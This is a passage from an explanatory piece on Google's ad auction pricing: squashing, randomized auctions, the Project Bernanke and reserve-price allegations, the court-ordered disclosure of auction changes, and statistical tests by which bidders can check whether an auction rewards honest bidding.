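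Squashing can also lower prices. Say the winner bids \$6.00 with a click rate of 6%, and the runner-up bids \$3.00 with a rate of 10%. The winner pays \$5.00 without squashing. At $s = 0.25$, the winner's rate rises to 7%, and it pays \$4.29. Google therefore earns more if it applies squashing mainly in auctions where the ad with the highest click rate tends to win.

A Google service sorted search queries into about 23 million clusters. A project called Potiron proposed to tune squashing by machine for individual clusters, increasing it where it lost few clicks for the extra revenue and decreasing it where it lost more. Jeunen and colleagues' neural network tuned squashing more finely, for each ad opportunity.

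### Format pricing and the randomized auction

Mehta's 2024 opinion describes two other pricing controls. One, format pricing, sets what an advertiser pays for the extra clicks from a larger ad, such as one with additional links or an image. If extra links raise clicks from 10 to 12 per hundred views, Google can adjust how much of the value of those two clicks it charges for. The advertiser sees a higher average price per click along with a better-looking ad, and can't easily tell how much of the increase is due to the new format.

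The randomized generalized second-price auction sometimes gives the better position, at random, to an ad with a slightly lower score. Suppose Google swaps the top two ads half the time whenever the runner-up's score is at least 80% of the winner's. An advertiser with a score of 10 and a rival at 9 would keep the top position only half the time. If the advertiser raised its bid enough to score 11.5, the rival's score would be less than 80% of its own, and it would always keep the position. Randomization gives advertisers a reason to bid more than they need to outrank their rivals. If many of them do, runners-up bid more too, and winners' prices rise.

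Randomization also has a more benign effect, since it gives a second advertiser some of the clicks that would otherwise all go to a narrow winner. Because the same rule produces both effects, knowing the rule isn't enough to determine why the operator adopted it.

Google could also raise prices without changing the pricing formula. Until 2014, advertisers could choose to enter only auctions in which the user's query matched their keyword exactly or nearly so. Google then removed that option. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recalled in its opinion on remedies that this "thickened" the auctions, meaning that more advertisers entered each one, and prices rose.

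### Stated purpose and measured success

Google said squashing was meant to help smaller advertisers. But according to the 2024 opinion, Google judged its success by revenue, and about 95% of queries showed the same ads with squashing as without it. On those queries, squashing could not have added a small advertiser to the page. Some small advertisers may have gained from the other 5%, which is still a very large number of queries. To find out, Google would have had to count the clicks or sales they gained, because revenue is a poor measure of those gains.

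In the slides, written for colleagues, Google instead says that pricing mechanisms are "specifically designed to extract value from advertisers" while losing as few clicks and provoking as little advertiser reaction as possible. They are not designed to increase clicks or serve users; Google has other mechanisms for that. The team evaluated new mechanisms partly by the revenue gained per unit of efficiency lost. In early live experiments, one mechanism still in development had a ratio of 8 to 1.

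An economist could write this goal as a loss function like those used to train neural auctions. It would put a large weight on revenue and penalize lost clicks and the loss of advertisers. Advertisers' surplus would affect the loss function only indirectly, because an advertiser who gets too little may lower its bids.

The slides also contain Google's justification. Teams across the company keep making ads more valuable to advertisers, and the pricing team wanted prices to follow that value, with what it called good "value sharing" between advertisers and Google. If better matching doubles what a click is worth to A while B's bid and click rate stay the same, a second-price auction leaves A's price at \$1.80 and A keeps all of the added value. Google did the work and might reasonably want a share. This is a reason to charge more, but it doesn't explain why Google told advertisers that squashing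 was there to help small bidders, and it sets no limit on how much of the value Google should take.

### Experiments on advertisers

Google tested price increases on live advertisers before launching them. In one experiment described in the 2024 opinion, it exposed 15% of advertisers to higher prices for six weeks and found that about half of the revenue gain lasted. The opinion also reports increases of 5.91% and 4.85% in the price per click.

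According to the slides, Google starts such a test by dividing queries into groups that behave like small separate markets, so that advertisers mostly compete with the same rivals within a group. It applies the new pricing to randomly chosen groups for several weeks and fits models to predict how advertisers would respond to larger or smaller pricing changes after a full launch.

The advertisers who took back half of the gain may not have noticed the change. A company that finds its ads less profitable than last month may lower its bids or cut its budget without knowing why, and automated bidding tools do this routinely. If bids fall after a price increase, an auditor has evidence that the increase hurt advertisers, but not that they knew about it.

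The team also measured how unevenly each change affected advertisers. For five mechanisms, the slides show what share of spending was in ad groups (sets of ads that an advertiser manages together) whose price per click changed by more than 12.5%, and what share of the gains came from those groups.

| Mechanism | Share of spending with a change above 12.5% | Share of gains from those ad groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
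| Potiron | 4% | 31% |
| Kabocha | 3.5% | 20% |
| Momiji | 13.4% | 21% |
| Gamma Yellow | 4% | 45% |
| Sapporo | 1.5% | 90% |

Google used the first column as a measure of risk and the second as a measure of how well the gains would last. Under Kabocha and Momiji, about four-fifths of the gains came from price changes of 12.5% or less, which an advertiser could easily take for ordinary variation. Under Sapporo, almost all the gains came from large changes to a very small part of the market. An auditor who looked only at the average advertiser would probably miss Sapporo.

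### Could one advertiser have noticed?

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google raised ad prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the "noise" of the auction. The court called these changes "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks".

Google's documents give a rough measure of the noise: half of advertisers saw their prices change by 10% or more from one week to the next. Take an advertiser for whom 10% is the typical weekly change. Suppose its average price per click varies around a steady level, with independent, normally distributed noise each week, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that noise as a share of the price. The difference between two weeks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Half of all draws from a normal distribution lie more than 0.6745 standard deviations from the mean, so

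$$0.6745 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 0.10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma \approx 0.105.$$

The advertiser compares its average price over $n$ weeks before a change with the average over $n$ weeks after it. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of size $\delta$. The standard formula gives

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{0.1725}{\delta^2}.$$

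| Price increase | Weeks needed before and again after |
| --- | --- |
| 4.85% | 73 |
| 5% | 69 |
| 5.91% | 49 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 17% | 6 |

To detect a 5% increase, the advertiser needs 69 weeks of records from before the increase and 69 weeks from after it, or more than two and a half years in total. If an experiment lasts six weeks and the advertiser has records from the six weeks before it, the smallest increase the advertiser could reliably detect is about 17%.

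An advertiser with half the noise needs a quarter of the time, or about 17 weeks on each side of the change for a 5% increase. But the calculation understates the difficulty in other ways, because it assumes that the advertiser knows when the change happened and that Google makes no other change during the whole period. An advertiser who has to search for the date needs a stricter test, because some of the many possible dates will look suspicious by chance.

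Independence between weeks matters most. Prices often drift, with each week's price starting from last week's instead of returning to a fixed level. In the extreme case, each week's change adds to the one before, so only the week in which an increase arrives provides evidence of it, and more records don't help. With weekly changes of the same size as before, a 5% increase would trigger the advertiser's test about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

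### What pooled records add

Advertisers can learn much more by combining their records. If the noise were independent across advertisers, 69 of them pooling data from one week before a change and one week after could learn as much as a single advertiser learns from 69 weeks on each side.

In practice the noise is partly shared, since advertisers meet in the same auctions and face the same holidays and news events. The shared part doesn't average out, however many advertisers join. If any two advertisers' weekly noise has a correlation of 0.1, detecting a 5% increase takes at least seven weeks on each side, which is still far fewer than 69.

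A price experiment on a minority of advertisers is harder to detect, because advertisers who pool their data can't tell which of them Google has selected. If 15% of advertisers pay 5% more, the average price in the pool rises by only 0.75%. Even with independent noise, the pool would need about 510 advertisers to detect this rise by comparing the six weeks before it with the six weeks after.

Better records would also reduce the noise. An advertiser's average price changes partly because users search for different things each week and its ads appear in different positions. Google knew this and used a measure of price that controlled for the mix of advertisers. Advertisers had less data, and in 2020 Google, citing privacy, cut back the reports that showed them which searches had triggered their ads.

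Suppose a pool does establish that prices rose by 5% in March. It still doesn't know why. In the earlier example, A's price could have gone from \$1.80 to \$1.89 in at least three ways:

- B raised its bid from \$3.00 to \$3.15.
- B's ad improved, and Google correctly raised its predicted click rate from 6% to 6.3%.
- Google squashed the click rates with $s = 0.075$.

A's records are identical under all three explanations. If B belongs to the pool, the members can check B's bid and rule out the first. They need to know whether B's true click rate changed to tell the second from the third. B can estimate that rate from its own clicks, but would need about 49,000 views of the ad to distinguish 6.3% from 6%. Even a clear mismatch wouldn't prove squashing, because Google predicts clicks for a particular user and query, and could honestly give B a rate above its average in the auctions where it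 meets A.

Google could settle the matter by producing the click rates it predicted and the click rates it used in the score. Bidders who pool their data have neither, so they can tell that prices rose and roughly when, but they have to ask the operator why.

### Three programs alleged in the ad tech case

Google ran several of the products used to sell ads on other companies' websites. Google Ads bid on behalf of advertisers. AdX, an exchange, auctioned the ad space. DFP served website owners (publishers) and decided which ad filled each slot. Texas and other states sued over this business in 2020, and the Justice Department filed its own suit in 2023. The descriptions of the three programs below follow the allegations in those suits, and the numbers are illustrative.

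The states alleged that from 2013, under a program called Project Bernanke, Google Ads changed the bids it sent to AdX. Suppose two of its advertisers bid 10 and 8, and a buyer using another company's tool bids 5. In an honest second-price auction, the winner pays 8 and, leaving fees aside, the publisher receives 8. Under the alleged program, Google Ads held back the bid of 8. The auction price fell to 5, so the publisher received 5, but the winner still paid 8 and the difference of 3 went into a pool. In a later auction, where its best advertiser bid 6 and an outside buyer bid 7, Google Ads could raise the 6 to 8, win at a price of 7, charge the advertiser 6 and take the missing 1 from the pool.

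The advertiser in the first auction pays the price set by the rules. The publisher gets less than it should, and the outside buyer loses the second auction to an advertiser who had bid less. Each sees a result that could have come from an auction that followed its rules, as in Akbarpour and Li's example of the middleman who quotes different prices to each side. If the publisher and the winning advertiser compared their records of the first auction, they would find that the advertiser had paid 8 and the publisher had received 5. But unless they knew the fee for that sale, they couldn't tell whether the gap was wrong. Google acknowledged that it had not disclosed the details of the program to publishers. It denied doing anything improper and said the data it used was comparable to what other buying tools had.

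**Dynamic revenue share** made the fee itself variable. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers pay a share of roughly a fifth for access to Google Ads' demand through AdX. Suppose a publisher wants at least 8 for a slot and the best bid on AdX is 9.50. After a 20% fee the publisher would get 7.60, so AdX would lose the sale. If Google cuts its fee to about 16%, the publisher gets 8 and AdX makes the sale. Google can then take more than 20% on other sales where the bid is well above the publisher's minimum, and keep its average at 20%.

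A publisher who checks only the average fee would find that Google charged what it had promised. The discount also helps the publisher sell slots that would otherwise have gone unsold. The objection is that Google could choose the fee after seeing the bids, which gave AdX an advantage over exchanges that had to commit to a fee in advance.

The states alleged that from 2015 Google used buyers' past bids on AdX to set a separate reserve price for each buyer, a practice called Reserve Price Optimization, while buyers believed they were in an ordinary second-price auction. If a buyer regularly bids 10 and its strongest rival usually bids 4, a personal reserve of 8 raises its usual price from 4 to 8, and the buyer would think that someone else had bid 8. A buyer who bid honestly was therefore supplying the data for its own reserve, the problem that Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's design avoids.

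Reserve price optimization takes money from advertisers and passes most of it to publishers, while Bernanke, as the states describe it, takes money from publishers. An audit that used only advertisers' records could therefore detect reserve price optimization but would have little chance of detecting Bernanke.

Brinkema's April 2025 opinion is narrower than the complaints. She found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers (such as DFP) and ad exchanges, and had illegally tied DFP to AdX. She rejected a third claim, about a market for the networks through which advertisers buy. Her decision concerns the exclusion of competitors and does not establish that Bernanke or reserve price optimization defrauded bidders. The complaints' estimates of what those programs earned remain allegations. The evidence on squashing is stronger because Mehta made findings on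 it after a trial.

### The order to disclose changes to search auctions

Mehta decided on remedies in the search case in September 2025. The plaintiffs wanted Google to send them and a Technical Committee, a group of experts who would help enforce the judgment, a monthly report of every change to its text ad auctions. For each change Google considered material, it would have to include its public notice or explain why none was necessary. Google objected that the reports were unnecessary, would be a heavy burden, and might reveal trade secrets.

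The judge largely sided with the plaintiffs. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that Google must publicly disclose material changes so that it could not raise prices by "secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions". Because a Google executive had testified that reporting all changes could mean thousands of disclosures a year, the court asked the plaintiffs and the committee to work out which changes count as material. It suggested full launches, or other changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than a certain percentage. Public notices must not reveal trade secrets.

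Notice of this kind would give advertisers the date of a change, which the calculation above took for granted and which they otherwise lack. A pool of advertisers could then compare prices before and after that date. The threshold leaves some gaps, however:

- Small changes add up. With a threshold of 5%, Google could make four changes of 4% each and raise prices by 17% without reporting any of them.
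- The typical advertiser may be unaffected. A mechanism like Sapporo, which took 90% of its gains from ad groups with 1.5% of spending, might not move the typical price at all.
- The test depends on what Google expects a change to do, so the committee would need access to Google's forecasts and experiments to enforce it.

It is also unclear what counts as a change when a model does the tuning. Google's witness said a change is hard to define even in today's auctions. If a system adjusts squashing every day in 23 million clusters, no single adjustment would come near a threshold. A sensible rule would be to measure the whole system's effect on prices over a period, for example by comparing them with prices in a small random share of auctions that keep the old rules.

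The court refused the plaintiffs' request that Google give advertisers a record of each ad shown or clicked, including the query, position and price. Google already provided nearly all of these measures in aggregated form, and the court saw no convincing evidence that finer data would increase competition. It also declined to restore exact keyword matching or to order real-time exports of advertising data, which had played no part in the findings against Google. The court decided these requests under competition law, but for an audit, the records of individual ads would have been the most useful part of the package, because they would have removed much of the noise from a changing mix of queries and positions.

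Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025. It lasts six years and was to take effect after 60 days, in early February 2026, except for the provisions on the Technical Committee, which took effect immediately. In the accompanying *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave Google an express right to object to how the plaintiffs and the committee carry out the judgment, and ordered the plaintiffs to report on progress within 90 days of the effective date. Google can therefore contest the threshold before it has to report anything under it.

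### The ruling against publishing the auction logic

The Justice Department asked for more in the ad tech case, where it wanted Google to sell AdX and publish the code DFP uses to make the final choice of which ad fills a slot. An expert had estimated that opening up this code would take about 24 months. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema rejected both requests, along with a proposal that Google might later have to sell the rest of DFP. She accepted most of the two sides' proposals for rules on Google's conduct, with modifications.

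Publishing the final rule would have let outsiders read it instead of inferring it from prices, but it would not have exposed everything in the complaints. Bernanke allegedly changed bids before they reached the auction, so the code that picked the winner could have contained nothing deceptive.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026), Google agreed during the remedies phase to disclose how its "black-box" ad auctions work. It also committed that its tool for advertisers would not bid in a discriminatory way that harms advertisers and publishers, and the court prohibited bidding that favors Google's own products. These commitments address the conduct alleged in Project Bernanke more directly than publishing DFP's code would have. But a description of an auction only states its rules, so an auditor would need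 logs from live auctions to check that Google follows them. The summary is the department's account of its own success, and it does not make clear how detailed the disclosure must be.

Brinkema gave the parties 30 days from the September order to propose a final judgment, including both sides' versions of any disputed provisions. Her full opinion, at first under seal, became public later that month. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the department might still appeal the refusal to break up the business. Google has appealed too. In Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*, publishers with their own lawsuit in New York argue that Google's appeal is no reason to postpone their trial.

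Both sides have also appealed in the search case. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. Google argues that it competed on the merits and wants the court to throw out the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026.

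If Google wins that appeal, its duty to disclose auction changes would probably end along with the rest of the judgment. It is still unclear how large an expected price increase must be before Google has to announce it, and whether the order has yet led to any notice that advertisers would not otherwise have received.

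## Tests a bidder can run by changing its own bids

An advertiser can study the prices it pays, even though it can't force an exchange to hand over its logs. The ad buyer NextRoll (2018) compared its bids with the prices it paid on exchanges that were supposed to run second-price auctions. On one exchange, the price was often about 90% of the bid. On another, NextRoll almost never paid just a small fraction of its bid when it won.

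In an honest second-price auction, a rival's bid sets the price, so there is no reason for it to stay so close to the winner's bid. A weaker pattern would prove little, however, because advertisers and their rivals both bid more for valuable users, and high bids and high prices therefore go together even when the seller is honest. A bidder can avoid this problem by changing its bids at random. If it flips a coin to decide whether to bid 10% more, the change has nothing to do with the user or the rivals, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the bid itself.

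### Two experiments that fail

In *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Lahaie, Munoz Medina and colleagues (2018) looked for an experiment that would reveal whether a seller uses a bidder's past bids to set that bidder's later reserve prices. The bidder could split the auctions at random, bid more in one part, and check whether the reserve there rises, but this obvious test can go wrong in two ways.

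The first mistake is to add a fixed amount to each bid. Suppose a bidder without rivals has a value of 3 with probability 0.4 and a value of 1 otherwise. If the seller learns this from honest bids, it sets a reserve of 3, which earns 1.2 on average, because a reserve of 1 earns only 1. If the bidder adds 1 to every bid, the seller sees bids of 4 and 2. A reserve of 4 would then earn 1.6 on average and a reserve of 2 would earn 2, so the seller lowers the reserve from 3 to 2, and the bidder could easily conclude that high bids do no harm.

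Lahaie and colleagues show that the reserve is guaranteed to move in the right direction only if the hazard rate of the bidder's values never decreases. But multiplying every bid by the same factor moves the reserve in the right direction for any distribution. If every bid rises by 20%, raising any reserve by 20% increases the seller's revenue from it by 20%, so the best reserve also rises by 20%.

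The second mistake is to change a random half of the bids and compare it with the other half. Sellers often learn a separate reserve for each part of their traffic, such as mobile visitors to one website. Suppose the bidder's values in one part are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it has no rivals, so that honest bids lead to a reserve of 0.5. If the bidder raises a random half of its bids by 20%, the seller learns from all the bids together and sets a reserve of about 0.545 for both halves, so comparing them shows no difference in the reserve. The bidder should instead raise all its bids for that website and device by 20% and leave its bids in a similar part unchanged. The reserves would then be 0.6 and 0.5.

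In the recommended design, the bidder therefore multiplies its bids by the same factor throughout each group of auctions for which the seller learns a reserve. The bidder has to guess how the seller divides its traffic, but it does not need to see the reserve, because the effect shows up in what it pays. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues), an earlier workshop paper, adds that the test loses power if the seller restricts its reserves for other business reasons. For example, if the seller caps the reserve at 0.5, the 20% increase has no effect on it.

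### Two conditions for honest bidding over time

Past bids can affect more than reserves. An exchange may also throttle a bidder, inviting it to fewer auctions if its past bids were low, which gives the bidder a reason to bid too much. In *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Deng and Lahaie (2019) avoid writing a separate test for each such policy by asking what all dynamically incentive compatible auctions have in common when the seller doesn't know how much bidders care about the future.

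Let $\gamma$ be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a bidder puts on its surplus in the next period compared with this one. Deng and Lahaie prove that honest bidding is optimal for every $\gamma$ if and only if two conditions hold:

- Each auction is truthful on its own.
- The surplus a bidder can expect from bidding honestly in later auctions does not depend on its earlier bids.

A bidder with $\gamma = 0$ cares only about the current auction, which gives the first condition. The second follows because a small lie in a truthful auction costs the bidder very little, as in the earlier example of a shared reserve. If the lie also improved the bidder's later terms, a patient bidder would lie. A seller who knew $\gamma$ could adjust today's price to offset that incentive exactly, but the adjustment would be wrong for a bidder with a different $\gamma$.

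### Testing each auction

To test the first condition, the bidder multiplies its value $v$ in each auction by $1-\varepsilon$, 1 or $1+\varepsilon$, chosen at random. It then works out its surplus as if the bid $b$ were its true value:

$$\hat u(b) = b\,x(b) - p(b).$$

In a truthful auction, Myerson's payment formula implies that $\hat u$ rises at the rate $x(b)$, the chance of winning. Since that chance never falls as the bid rises,

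$$\frac{\hat u(v) - \hat u((1-\varepsilon)v)}{\varepsilon} \;\le\; v\,x(v) \;\le\; \frac{\hat u((1+\varepsilon)v) - \hat u(v)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The bidder can enter only one bid per auction, so it compares averages over many auctions. The middle term is the average value of what it wins. For example, suppose a bidder has a value of 0.5, its only rival's bids are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The first-price weight $\kappa$ is how far the price moves from the second-highest bid toward the winner's own bid.

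| Auction | Lower bound | Value won | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price ($\kappa = 0$) | 0.2375 | 0.25 | 0.2625 |
| Mixed ($\kappa = 0.2$) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| First-price ($\kappa = 1$) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last two auctions break the upper bound. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the estimates less noisy but also moves the bounds apart, so the test can miss small violations. In this example the test can't detect a first-price weight below about 4.8%, however many auctions the bidder enters. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limit is about 0.5%, but the bidder needs far more auctions to measure such small differences.

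In *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, Deng (2020) tried the tests on more than 20 million Google Ad Exchange auction records, covering one large advertiser over a week. The bids were real but the auction rules were simulated, so the results show what the tests can detect, not how Google's exchange behaved. The simulated seller ran a second-price auction on the first day and used the advertiser's bids to calculate revenue-maximizing reserve prices. It applied these prices for the next six days while raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

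With bid changes of 5% or 9%, the test detected every $\kappa$ from 0.2 upward. With changes of 1%, it missed 0.2 but caught the rest, and the advertiser lost very little surplus in percentage terms, though that can still be a lot of money for an advertiser this large. At $\kappa = 0$, the test correctly found no violation. But that auction already charged reserves that the seller had learned from the advertiser's own bids, which a test of single auctions can't reveal.

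### Testing the effect on later auctions

To test the second condition, the bidder divides its traffic into $n$ buckets, for example by website and type of device. On the first day, it draws a random percentage change $z_j$ for each bucket $j$, evenly from a range such as −20% to +20%, and applies it to all bids in that bucket. After that it bids honestly everywhere. On a later day $k$, it records its average surplus $\bar u_k(j)$ in each bucket and calculates

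$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} z_j\,\bar u_k(j).$$

If past bids don't matter, the result is zero on average. A negative result means that higher bids led to worse terms, as with a learned reserve price, and a positive result means better terms, as with throttling.

For example, a bidder without rivals might have values spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each of two buckets. It raises its bids by 20% in the first bucket and lowers them by 20% in the second. A seller that learns from these bids sets reserves of 0.6 and 0.4. The bidder's average surplus the next day is 0.08 in the first bucket and 0.18 in the second, so the statistic is $(0.2 \times 0.08 - 0.2 \times 0.18)/2 = -0.01$. With a fixed reserve of 0.5, the surplus is 0.125 in both buckets and the statistic is zero.

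Sellers may take several days to react, so the bidder repeats the calculation for each later day. Deng also simulated sellers that set the advertiser's terms using its total surplus over two or four days, to see how delay affects the test. The table shows the results of both experiments. The cost is the average share of surplus the advertiser gave up on the day it changed its bids.

| Largest change in bids | Cost | What the test detected |
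| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9% | Learned reserves, for $\kappa$ up to 0.6 |
| 20% | 3.1% | Learned reserves, for any $\kappa$ below 1; totals over two days |
| 30% | 7.8% | Learned reserves, for any $\kappa$ below 1 |
| 40% | 12.7% | Totals over four days |

The cost of a test grows roughly with the square of the change in bids, so a seller that reacts more slowly is much more expensive to catch. When the seller took four days to react instead of two, the necessary change in bids doubled and the cost quadrupled. To keep monitoring the seller, an advertiser would have to pay this cost again for every new test. At $\kappa = 1$ the test found nothing, because an honest bidder in a first-price auction has no surplus for a reserve to take away.

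The advertiser's buckets did not have to match the seller's groups exactly. The simulated seller grouped auctions by website and device, and the test worked about as well when the advertiser grouped them by website alone. Each of the seller's groups then lay inside one of the advertiser's buckets, so all the bids in that group changed by the same percentage. Buckets finer than the seller's groups would bring back the problem of the random split.

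One of the simulated sellers passed both tests but left the advertiser no expected surplus on the last day. It ran ordinary second-price auctions until then. On the last day, it compared the advertiser's average surplus so far with the surplus it forecast for that day. If the average was at least as high, the seller charged an entry fee equal to the forecast and used no reserve. Otherwise it shut the advertiser out. The advertiser expected to gain nothing either way, so it had no reason to bid dishonestly earlier. Because the advertiser was shut out about half the time, the seller collected about half of the surplus the advertiser would otherwise have had that day, and the rest was lost.

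### A single number for incentives

A test that an auction passes or fails is not much use for comparing two auctions that both fail. In *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility*, Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2020) turn the same small bid changes into a score:

$$\text{i-SIC} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{E\big[\hat u((1+\varepsilon)v)\big] - E\big[\hat u((1-\varepsilon)v)\big]}{2\varepsilon\,E\big[v\,x(v)\big]}.$$

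For the second-price auction in the earlier example, with $v = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\hat u$ is 0.15125 when the bidder raises its bid and 0.10125 when it lowers it. The score is $0.05/(0.2 \times 0.25) = 1$, as it is for every truthful auction. In a first-price auction the price equals the bid, so $\hat u$ and the score are always zero. A mixture of the two auctions has a score of $1-\kappa$.

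The score's distance from 1 measures how much a bidder would gain by shading slightly. At a score of 0.8, an honest bidder that cut all its bids by 1% would gain about 0.2% of the value it wins. A bidder can't tell from the score how far to shade, because the score is zero for all first-price auctions, while the best bid depends on the competition.

The metric also works for less familiar rules, such as the soft floors that some exchanges have allegedly used. Under this rule, a bidder who wins with a bid between a low floor and a high floor pays that bid. A bidder who wins with a bid above the high floor pays the second-highest bid or the high floor, whichever is greater. The score is 1 minus the share of the bidder's winnings, measured by value, that comes from values between the two floors. If that share is a quarter, the score is 0.75.

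For repeated auctions, the metric adds the effect of today's bids on later surplus:

$$\text{i-DIC} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{\Delta_1(\varepsilon) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Delta_t(\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon\,E\big[v_1 x_1(v_1)\big]}.$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is the numerator of the first formula, and $\Delta_t$ is the difference in the bidder's surplus at stage $t$ between having raised and having lowered its first bids, with honest bidding from then on. If the seller runs second-price auctions and uses the first bids to set a later reserve $r$ at a fixed percentile, the metric becomes

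$$\text{i-DIC} = 1 - \frac{\gamma\,r\,(1-F(r))\,G(r)}{E\big[v_1 x_1(v_1)\big]},$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the bidder's values and $G(r)$ is the probability that every rival bid is below $r$.

To see how the score changes as the seller gets more aggressive, suppose a bidder has no rivals, values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\gamma = 1$. The bidder gets the item for free on the first day and faces the learned reserve on the second.

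| Learned reserve | Metric | Seller's revenue on day 2 | Bidder's surplus on day 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The score is lowest at the reserve that maximizes revenue and rises at higher reserves, while the bidder's surplus keeps falling. At a reserve of 0.9, the bidder rarely buys, so it would gain little from a slightly lower reserve and has less reason to shade its bids. An auditor who took a high score as a sign of good treatment would prefer a reserve of 0.9 to one of 0.25.

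Deng found the same pattern when simulating learned reserves on more than 5 million records from the Google Ad Exchange, even though the theory doesn't guarantee it in real auctions, where bidders have rivals. Revenue-maximizing reserves lowered the score of a second-price auction from 1 to 0.8, the same effect as a first-price weight of 0.2. Raising or lowering those reserves by 25% or 50% brought the score back up.

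### Searching for the most profitable bid

Small bid changes show whether a slight lie pays, but not how much a bidder could gain from the best lie. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, measure this directly by trying out many bids in live auctions. They define regret as

$$\text{rgt}(v) = \max_{b}\; E\big[u(v; b) - u(v; v)\big],$$

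where $u(v; b)$ is the surplus of a bidder with value $v$ that bids $b$, averaged over the rivals' bids.

A bidder's average gain from its best single false bid is smaller than the regret used to train neural auctions, which is calculated from the best false bid in each auction separately. In Vickrey's example with three bidders, the bidder with a value of 15 gains nothing by bidding 15 and 2.81 on average by bidding 10, so its regret by the first measure is 2.81. If it could see its rivals' bids and narrowly beat them every time, it would gain 6.11 on average. Real bidders can't see those bids, so 2.81 is closer to what a false bid is worth in practice.

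In what Feng and colleagues call the advertiser problem, the bidder knows its value. Each day it splits its $n$ auctions at random into $m+1$ blocks, bids honestly in one block, and tries a different bid in each of the others. Then it records how often each bid won and what it paid on average. To choose the next day's bids, their algorithm, Regret-UCB, gives every possible bid an optimistic score:

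$$\hat g(b)\,v - \hat p(b) + 2U\sqrt{\frac{2(m+1)\ln t}{n\,N(b)}}.$$

The first two terms are the bidder's average surplus from bid $b$ so far, since $\hat g$ is the win rate and $\hat p$ is the average payment. The last term is an allowance for uncertainty. It shrinks with $N(b)$, the number of days on which the bidder has tried $b$, while $U$ is a limit on how large the surplus can be and $t$ is the day. The bidder uses the $m$ bids with the highest scores. A bid that it has hardly tried therefore gets a chance, and one that keeps doing badly drops out. If the bidder chooses among $|B|$ possible bids, the error in its estimate of regret after $T$ days is of the order

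$$\frac{|B|}{T}\left(\frac{\ln T}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right).$$

An intermediary that bids for many advertisers has a harder problem because it wants to know the highest regret any of them could have. Suppose a bid of 8 wins 60% of auctions at an average cost of 3.00 per auction entered, and a bid of 10 wins 70% at a cost of 4.20. An advertiser with a value of 10 would make 2.80 by bidding honestly and 3.00 by bidding 8, so its regret is at least 0.20. An advertiser with a value of 15 would do better by bidding 10. The intermediary can make this comparison for every value from the same two observations, so it doesn't need a real advertiser for each one. But it has to search over pairs of values and bids, so the error bound has an extra factor of $|B|$ next to each $\ln T$.

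Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated auctions for five ad slots with 20 rivals and 1,000 possible bids. With 1,024 auctions per day, 8 blocks worked best for the advertiser and 4 for the intermediary. With fewer blocks, the bidder tries too few bids, and with more, each block has too few auctions to give a reliable average. The method did better than choosing bids at random or following a simple rule that usually repeats the best bids so far.

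An advertiser loses less money on this search than it might on the other tests, because the algorithm concentrates on the bids that earn the most. Feng and colleagues point out that an advertiser could use the same algorithm just to bid well. The measurement also covers the whole chain between advertiser and website, where an intermediary and a publisher may each run an auction with its own secret code. But the method assumes that the competition and the rules follow the same distribution every day. If the seller learns from the test bids, the regret changes while the bidder is measuring it.

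### Envy

IC-Envy, a measure that Deng attributes to Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, requires no experiments. It compares what a bidder received with what others received at the prices they paid. In auctions for ad positions, it either equals regret or sets an upper limit on it.

In the earlier example of two ad slots, an honest advertiser gains 200 from the top slot but would have gained 810 from the second slot at its lower price. The difference, 610, is the advertiser's envy. The advertiser could have gained exactly that much more by bidding 7 and taking the second slot, so one run of the auction is enough to find its regret.

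The comparison requires the other winners' prices and clicks, which bidders don't normally see. Measuring envy therefore suits an operator or an auditor with full logs better than a single advertiser. Deng also knows of no version for repeated auctions, so the measure can't show whether past bids affect later terms.

### What a bidder's own bids cannot reveal

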